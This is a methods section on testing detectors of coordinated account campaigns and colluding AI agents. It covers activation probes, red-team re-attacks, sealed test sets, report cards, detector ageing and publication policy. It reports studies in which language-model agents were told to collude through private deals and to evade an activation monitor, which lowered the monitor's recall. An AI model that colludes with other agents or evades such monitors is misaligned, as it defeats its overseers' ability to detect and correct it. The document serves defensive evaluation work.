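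Removing the instruction also gave the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain some of the drop. But a comparison without that problem also suggests that the probe responds partly to the instruction itself. When agents were instructed to collude but neither made a private deal nor voted for the chosen option, the probe still flagged 59% of cases, compared with 90% when agents acted on the instruction.

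The evidence for the third pitfall is weaker. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given the option each agent supported in every public message. It caught 5% of committee attempts at 1% false positives. They treat this as an upper limit for anyone who reads the public record, but one of their own language-model judges caught 25% at the same false-positive rate from the public conversation alone. The judge presumably used tone and choice of arguments, which a list of positions leaves out. The control is still worth using, but an evaluator should report the best result from several readers as a lower bound on what text can reveal.

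To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained to separate those who joined from those who refused couldn't rely on the instruction, because every agent had it. With the instruction removed, the probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUC of 0.73, better than the earlier probe's 0.61. It was much weaker as a detector, and the first version caught 19% of committee attempts at a 1% false positive rate. Adding more kinds of innocent agents to the training data raised this to 30% and then 45%. Mohsin and Rahman call these variants exploratory, and 45% is the best of the three results, so a fresh test might well give a lower figure. Adding more examples of agents that joined didn't help.

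The two studies don't establish how well probes detect collusion that nobody requested. Mohsin and Rahman's instruction-level probe did no better than guessing on recorded episodes of this kind, while a simple word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.89 because the agents discussed their plans openly. Rose and colleagues found open discussion in only 2 of 229 cases in their own version of the same setting. The two studies examined different recordings and different parts of the conversation, so we can't tell from either result how visible such collusion usually is.

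All three controls can be adapted for detectors that group accounts. Data collected after a platform exposed a campaign may include suspensions or news coverage that reveal which accounts took part, so the evaluator should use only data from before the exposure. In a simulated campaign, some accounts can receive the operator's plan and ignore it. It also helps to compare the detector with a very simple rule. Mohsin and Rahman used only message length, speaking order, number of messages and group size, and separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUC of 0.88. If a rule based on four such features does nearly as well as the detector, the test is probably too easy.

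Another warning sign is a detector that succeeds when there is no coordination to detect. In an early version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, a probe always caught a "colluder" that had no partners. This helped convince them that the probe was using a shortcut, and they redesigned the test.

### Telling a general repair from a patch

Training a detector on one red team's attacks can repeat the same problem, because the detector may learn that team's habits. For example, adding refusers to the collusion probe's training data fixed the reported failure almost perfectly, but the retrained probe still depended on the instruction.

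A patch stops the attacks that the developers have seen, whereas a general repair also stops other attacks that exploit the same weakness. Suppose a red team gets past a detector by having its accounts take turns, always in the same order. The developers could patch the detector to recognise that order, or make a general repair by improving how it links accounts over time. These invented figures compare recall after each change, with the threshold reset to keep the false-positive rate at 1%.

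| Attacks | Before | After a patch | After a general repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red team's recorded attacks | 20% | 95% | 90% |
| New attacks in which accounts take turns | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| Attacks from other families | 60% | 55% | 63% |

The patch looks like the better choice on the recorded attacks but not on the new ones, so someone who hasn't seen the repair should write the new attacks, varying everything except the weakness itself. Leave-one-family-out tests can then show whether the repair depends on examples of the held-out family. The evaluator can also remove whatever clue the detector might be relying on, as Mohsin and Rahman did with the instruction. Here, that means shuffling the order of the accounts while keeping the rest of the attack the same. If recall collapses after the shuffle, the repair was only a patch.

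When recall falls after attackers change their behaviour, the detector doesn't always need retraining. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their activations, recall fell from 87% to 71%, and it fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Most of the loss came from a general drop in scores, and false alarms almost disappeared too. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Evaluators should therefore compare versions at the same measured false-positive rate before deciding that a detector can no longer recognise an attack.

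Resetting a detector's threshold requires fresh innocent traffic. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe between the committee and code-review tasks, its AUC stayed above 0.96, but a threshold meant to give a 1% false-positive rate gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other.

Even a repair that passes all these checks may introduce a new weakness. Training against varied simulated attackers reduces the dependence on one team, but the best test is still a new attack by people who didn't help with the repair.

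### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed test set | Developers studying or training on the test campaigns | Fewer campaigns for development, and outsiders can't easily check the test |
| Separate teams for tuning and final testing | Knowledge of the test influencing the design | More staff and slower repairs |
| Query limits | Developers learning about the test from its scores | Less feedback on useful changes |
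| Dated refreshes | Years of fitting to the same old campaigns | Collecting and labelling new ones |
| Retirement of exposed campaigns | High scores on campaigns that developers or models have read about | Loss of rare, well-documented cases |

A sealed set leaves fewer campaigns for training, and it has to be fairly large to measure the detection rate precisely. Suppose a provider has 120 campaigns and seals 40. If the detector catches 70% of the sealed campaigns, the 95% interval for its detection rate is about 55% to 82%. Sealing 80 would narrow the interval to 59–79%, but would leave only 40 campaigns for development instead of 80. Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the set. An independent auditor could hold it, or the provider could publish the campaigns after retiring them from the set.

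The test campaigns also have to stay secret while the detector runs. A detector that sends conversations to another company's language model may disclose them to that company. The evaluator can run the model locally or get an agreement that the company won't store or train on the data.

Separate teams work only if the testers don't reveal details of the sealed set to the developers. Developers can learn what the set contains from a remark such as "you should look at slow campaigns." But they eventually need to know what the detector missed, and the campaigns they learn about then become development data, so later tests need new ones. A provider that runs four final tests a year, each with 40 fresh campaigns, would need 160 new campaigns a year.

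One compromise is to split the sealed campaigns randomly into halves before the test, then open one half afterwards and keep the other sealed. Opening only the missed campaigns would be a mistake, because the sealed set would then contain only campaigns the detector already catches.

Query limits are easy to impose, and they protect the test set better if the answers are coarse. The testers could report only whether recall exceeded 70%, or round it to the nearest 10 points. This would hide many real improvements of 3 points, but 40 campaigns are too few to measure such a small improvement reliably. The limit should cover every version that anyone tests, including failed experiments, because someone who sees only the final score can't tell whether it was the first result or the best of twenty.

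Refreshing the test makes scores from different years hard to compare, since the new campaigns may be harder. Running an old, unchanged detector on both years' sets can help. Suppose the current detector scores 88% on last year's set and 74% on this year's, while a detector frozen before anyone collected either set scores 75% and 63%. The old detector's 12-point drop suggests that most of the current detector's 14-point drop comes from harder campaigns. If the old detector had scored 74% on the new set, tuning to last year's campaigns would be the more likely explanation. Both sets need enough campaigns to rule out chance, and the old detector shouldn't rely on a clue that has since disappeared for unrelated reasons.

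A campaign is exposed once developers have examined it, or once a public report on it could have entered the training data of a language model that the detector uses. After it is retired from the main score, developers can still train on it or use it to check that a new version hasn't lost an old ability. Retiring a rare campaign can leave a kind of attack untested, for example if it was the only one in the test that AI agents started by themselves. To fill the gap, the evaluator can build new campaigns with the same structure but different accounts, targets and wording, and label them as synthetic.

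A small provider probably can't afford all five safeguards. It could sensibly start by sealing some campaigns and recording every query, since both need little more than discipline. Money for new campaigns is best spent just before an important decision, such as choosing between two detectors, when a score inflated by tuning would do the most damage.

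## Reporting the result and deciding when to test again

A provider's claim that its detector catches 90% of campaigns may accurately report a test result. To rely on it, people also need to know which campaigns the claim covers, how many innocent groups the detector flagged and how hard anyone tried to evade it. A short report card can give buyers and regulators this information.

### An invented report card

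Suppose an AI company's frozen detector is tested in September 2026 on campaigns of 40 steps each. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent groups that the detector flags in 30 days. Time to detection is the average number of steps before the first correct flag, with a missed campaign counted as 40 steps.

| Test | Independent campaigns | Recall (95% interval) | False-positive rate | Time to detection |
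|---|---|---|---|---|
| New campaigns by known actors | 60 | 90% (80–95%) | 1.0% | 12 steps |
| New actors, one campaign each | 30 | 70% (52–83%) | 1.0% | 22 steps |
| Left-out strategy family | 25 | 40% (23–59%) | 1.1% | 32 steps |
| Re-attack: 1 week, 50 accounts | 40 runs of one strategy | 70% (55–82%) | 1.2% | 23 steps |
| Re-attack: 1 month, 500 accounts | 40 runs of one strategy | 50% (35–65%) | 1.2% | 31 steps |
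| Re-attack: 3 months, 2,000 accounts | 40 runs of one strategy | 35% (22–50%) | 1.2% | 35 steps |

Four people who knew the detector's full design carried out the re-attack. At the end of each budget, the evaluator took their best strategy and ran it 40 more times. The card should also state the detector's version, its threshold, how long it keeps data and which innocent groups were in the test. If the detector checks requests before they are answered, the card should also state the delay this adds. Brown and colleagues report that their monitor added little delay except for the slowest 1% of requests.

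At most, these results show that in September 2026 this version caught about 70% of campaigns by new actors while flagging about 1% of innocent groups a month, and that four informed attackers with 2,000 accounts reduced its recall to about 35% in three months.

The results don't support the claim that the detector will catch 90% of next year's campaigns. That figure comes from actors whose earlier campaigns were in the training data, and none of them had reacted to this detector. The results also don't show that attackers with three months can't push recall below 35%. The re-attack found one strategy that lowers recall to an estimated 35%, so worst-case recall for that budget is probably no higher than 50%, the top of the interval. Another team might find a strategy that the detector never catches.

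### Counting campaigns instead of actions

Suppose a test contains 10,000 actions from 30 campaigns. A detector either catches a campaign or misses it, so the test gives only 30 results for campaign recall. The number of actions matters more if the evaluator reports the share of actions caught, but actions from the same campaign tend to be caught or missed together. A standard formula, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, corrects for this:

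effective number of actions = total actions/(1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

Here *m* is the average number of actions per campaign, about 333, and ρ is the correlation between results within a campaign. The 10,000 actions are equivalent to about 290 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and about 60 if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, each campaign counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out. For a group-level detector, ρ is likely to be high because one decision can flag every account in the group.

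If the detector catches all 30 campaigns, its true miss rate could still be quite high. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons the rule that if something hasn't happened in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. For 30 campaigns that is 10%. A detector that misses one campaign in ten would still catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time. Applying the rule to the 10,000 actions instead would give a limit of 0.03%, which is far too low.

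Several common methods also give misleading results with so few campaigns. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on a bell curve when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. If the detector catches 30 out of 30, such an interval has no width. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers another method, which repeatedly draws whole clusters (here, campaigns) at random and recalculates the score. Drawing whole campaigns is the right approach, but if the detector missed none of them, every draw gives 100%, so this interval has no width either. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for another common correction. The report card uses Wilson intervals, which work better with small samples.

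The re-attack intervals are too narrow for some purposes. All 40 runs use one strategy from one team, so the interval of 22–50% describes what would happen if somebody repeated that strategy. Intervals of this kind don't account for untried strategies, including any that a second team might find.

### Choosing between the average and the worst case

Which result to rely on depends on how much harm a missed campaign does. Suppose a provider expects 95 ordinary campaigns and 5 adaptive ones next year and must choose between two detectors with the same false-positive rate. The figures for adaptive campaigns come from the strongest attack the red team found.

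| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on ordinary campaigns | 90% | 78% |
| Recall on adaptive campaigns | 35% | 65% |
| Expected number of misses | 12.8 | 22.7 |
| Cost if every miss costs €10,000 | €127,500 | €226,500 |
| Cost if a missed adaptive campaign costs €500,000 | €1.72 million | €1.08 million |

If the campaigns are mostly spam and every miss costs about the same, A is the better choice because it has the better average. B is better if a missed adaptive campaign costs more than €76,000, which is 7.6 times the cost of missing an ordinary one. Choosing A also gives attackers a stronger reason to adapt, and B is better when more than 29% of campaigns are adaptive, even if all misses cost the same.

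If even one missed campaign would be a disaster, the provider should compare the detectors by the chance that at least one campaign gets through, not by expected cost. With five independent adaptive campaigns, that chance is 99.5% for A and 88% for B. B is better, but the provider also needs other safeguards, such as limits on what any account can do.

### How quickly detectors go out of date

Malware researchers began measuring how detectors age before researchers of coordinated accounts did. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested two well-known classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. When they mixed the years at random, the classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

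They also required the harmful and innocent apps in each test period to come from the same months. Otherwise a classifier can succeed by recognising the period, for instance from Android features that didn't exist earlier. A test that combines campaigns from 2021 with innocent traffic from 2026 would have the same fault.

To summarise ageing in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate the area under time. They average the scores of each pair of neighbouring months, then average the results. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give (0.8 + 0.6)/2, or 0.7. On this measure a third classifier, based on deep learning, scored 0.64 over two years, compared with 0.58 for the better of the original two. But the earlier one did better for the first few months, so a buyer would need to know how often the detector will be updated. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*,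 studied 259,230 apps over five years and concluded that stable performance needs regular retraining.

Two newer collections cover apps up to 2025. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on apps from 2013. The table gives results for the same type of classifier in each study.

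| Apps tested | *LAMDA*: malware missed | *LAMDA*: false-positive rate | *McNdroid*: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the training period | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.40 |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.36 |

The two studies share several researchers and a source of apps, so they don't confirm each other independently. Results also varied widely from year to year, and the decline wasn't always steady. When Kamol and colleagues also gave the classifier information about how apps behave and how their code is organised, its F1 rose from 0.40 in the middle period to 0.48 in the last.

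Detectors of language-model misuse may lose accuracy more slowly, at least over months. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of jailbreak prompts on one month of data from 2023. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade this detector, so the rise reflects drift alone. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining on the detector's own decisions cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. Piet and colleagues warn that this works only when attacks change gradually, because a detector that misses an entirely new attack will label it as harmless and then train on that wrong label.

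A retrained detector still needs another adaptive test. *REPLICANT* (2026) found that keeping malware detectors up to date and making them resistant to evasion were largely separate problems.

### Signs that call for a new test

None of these studies gives a safe interval between tests of a group-level detector. A provider can set a deadline for the next test, perhaps a year ahead, and test sooner if one of these signs appears.

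| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| A change to the detector's model, threshold, linking or data retention | Rerun the fixed tests, and repeat the re-attack unless the change is trivial |
| A new model or tool that attackers can use | Repeat the re-attack with it |
| A leak of the detector's design or the test campaigns | Re-attack with the leaked information and replace the exposed campaigns |
| Fewer alarms but no less harm | Search for missed campaigns and test the strategies they used |
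| A change in innocent traffic | Measure the false-positive rate again and reset the threshold |

The provider's own product launches are also a reason to test again. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day, so a test that starts a month after a launch may come too late. A leak of the detector's design is a weaker reason to test again if the re-attack team already had the design.

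A fall in alarms can mean that a detector is missing more attacks, so the provider also needs evidence of harm that doesn't come from the detector. Suppose alarms drop from 40 a month to 20, while customers and other companies still report about ten campaigns a month. If attackers had given up, the outside reports should have fallen too. In *LAMDA*, the classifier raised fewer false alarms as it missed more malware, so somebody who watched only for complaints from innocent users would have thought it was improving.

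The false-positive rate can change even if attackers do nothing new, for instance if many customers start using fleets of agents. *Beyond AUROC* points out that a threshold keeps its intended rate only on traffic similar to the traffic used to set it.

Software can monitor for some of these changes. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. The method detected 87% of the changes that Leong introduced. But most of those changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the test doesn't show that the method can detect when a classifier has become less accurate. False alarms rose 5.4-fold on mixed traffic unless Leong recalibrated the method. An alarm is a reasonable prompt for a new test,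 but a lack of alarms doesn't justify postponing one, because an attack that produces ordinary scores might not set off the alarm.

Waiting to test again until somebody identifies a new kind of attack can give attackers a head start. According to the review *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), researchers have usually responded only after recognising a new type of bot, by which time its makers can be several months ahead.

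### Staged campaigns in live traffic

A provider can check the report card by running harmless campaigns on its real service without telling the people who operate the detector. This tests the whole system, including the reviewers, with the real mix of innocent users.

Outsiders have done this on social media since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, run by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. In autumn 2025 the researchers published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and paid commercial sellers €252 for likes, comments, shares, views and followers. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered the engagement, then checked five weeks later whether each still existed.

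On average the platforms had removed 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. The average gives each platform equal weight, and removal rates ranged from 96% on VKontakte to 4% on TikTok. Removing accounts didn't always remove the purchased engagement. Bluesky removed 55% of the accounts, but all the engagement was still there after four weeks. The report gives TikTok's remaining engagement as 83% in the text and 68% in a table.

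These removal rates are weak evidence about how well the platforms detect coordination. The sellers used the same accounts for other customers, including people promoting cryptocurrency scams, so a platform may have removed an account for unrelated activity. We can also learn little about a careful operator from the sellers' cheap, reused accounts. The researchers couldn't calculate a false-positive rate because they couldn't see which innocent accounts the platforms removed.

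One result shows why defenders shouldn't know about a staged campaign. When the researchers showed TikTok a sample of the posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts but left it on the others.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also treat high prices for fake accounts as a sign of strong defences. Prices are easy for outsiders to check, but they don't match the removal rates well. A fake account cost just over one euro cent on X and about seven cents on TikTok, although X removed 82% of the accounts and TikTok removed 4%.

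A provider that stages its own campaigns knows exactly which accounts took part. It has to stop before anyone is hurt, so it can target a practice server it owns but can't test whether the detector would notice the final stage of a real attack on a customer. A few people outside the detection team should hold a list of the accounts and be able to end the exercise. They should also remove the staged activity from later training data, or the detector may learn to recognise the exercises.

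Providers usually stage too few campaigns to measure recall precisely. If a provider runs one a month and catches nine of twelve in a year, the 95% interval for recall is 47–91%, which is consistent with the report card's 70% for new actors. Catching only three of twelve would be a good reason to repeat the full test.

### Publishing detectors and test campaigns

Researchers who favour openness can point to *TESSERACT*. Pendlebury and colleagues had access to the apps and could rebuild or obtain the classifiers, so they were able to show that published scores were too high. Outsiders can't make such checks when companies don't publish comparable results. For example, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that Meta published figures on fake account removals for Facebook but not for Instagram, and that X had published no update for the period they studied.

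The argument for secrecy is that attackers read the same publications and use the same tools as defenders. *Trident* (2026) cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions to public detection services and change the code until nothing flags it. That is evidence of the risk in letting attackers query a detector as often as they like. A paper describing a detector doesn't give them that feedback, although published code might, since they could run it themselves.

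The risk from publishing test campaigns depends on whether attackers already know the methods. Piet and colleagues released their collection of jailbreaks because the techniques were already public, and argued that the benefit to defenders outweighed the remaining risk. That reasoning doesn't apply when a red team finds a new strategy that the provider can't yet stop.

Publishing a detector's design would do little harm if recall is about the same against attackers who know the design as against attackers who get only yes-or-no feedback. If recall is much lower against attackers who know the design, it makes sense to publish the lower figure but keep the design details private while repairing the weakness.

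Much of the dispute is about who should get access to what. Haque and colleagues, for example, published the features they extracted from the apps in *LAMDA*, but obtained the apps from a repository that requires authenticated academic access. A provider could divide access to a group-level detector in a similar way.

| Who | What they receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The report card, labelling rules and general descriptions of strategy families | Whether the provider's claims match its results |
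| Approved researchers | Retired campaigns with personal details removed, and limited queries to an older version | How the detector compares with others |
| Independent evaluators under contract | The frozen detector, its full design and the sealed campaigns, on the provider's own systems | Whether the card is accurate, and whether a new attack succeeds |

Even a report card can help attackers, because they can see from a row with 40% recall which strategy to try. The provider can publish the figure immediately under a general label and withhold the details until it has repaired the detector, with a fixed deadline for releasing them so that the delay can't become permanent.

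Independent evaluators need enough time and freedom to produce meaningful results. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave outside investigators six days of access but chose the period they could study. A contract for testing a detector should let the evaluators choose their own attacks and publish the recall they measure, even if it embarrasses the provider. The provider may reasonably ask them to leave out details that would help an attacker, as long as they mark each omission in the report.
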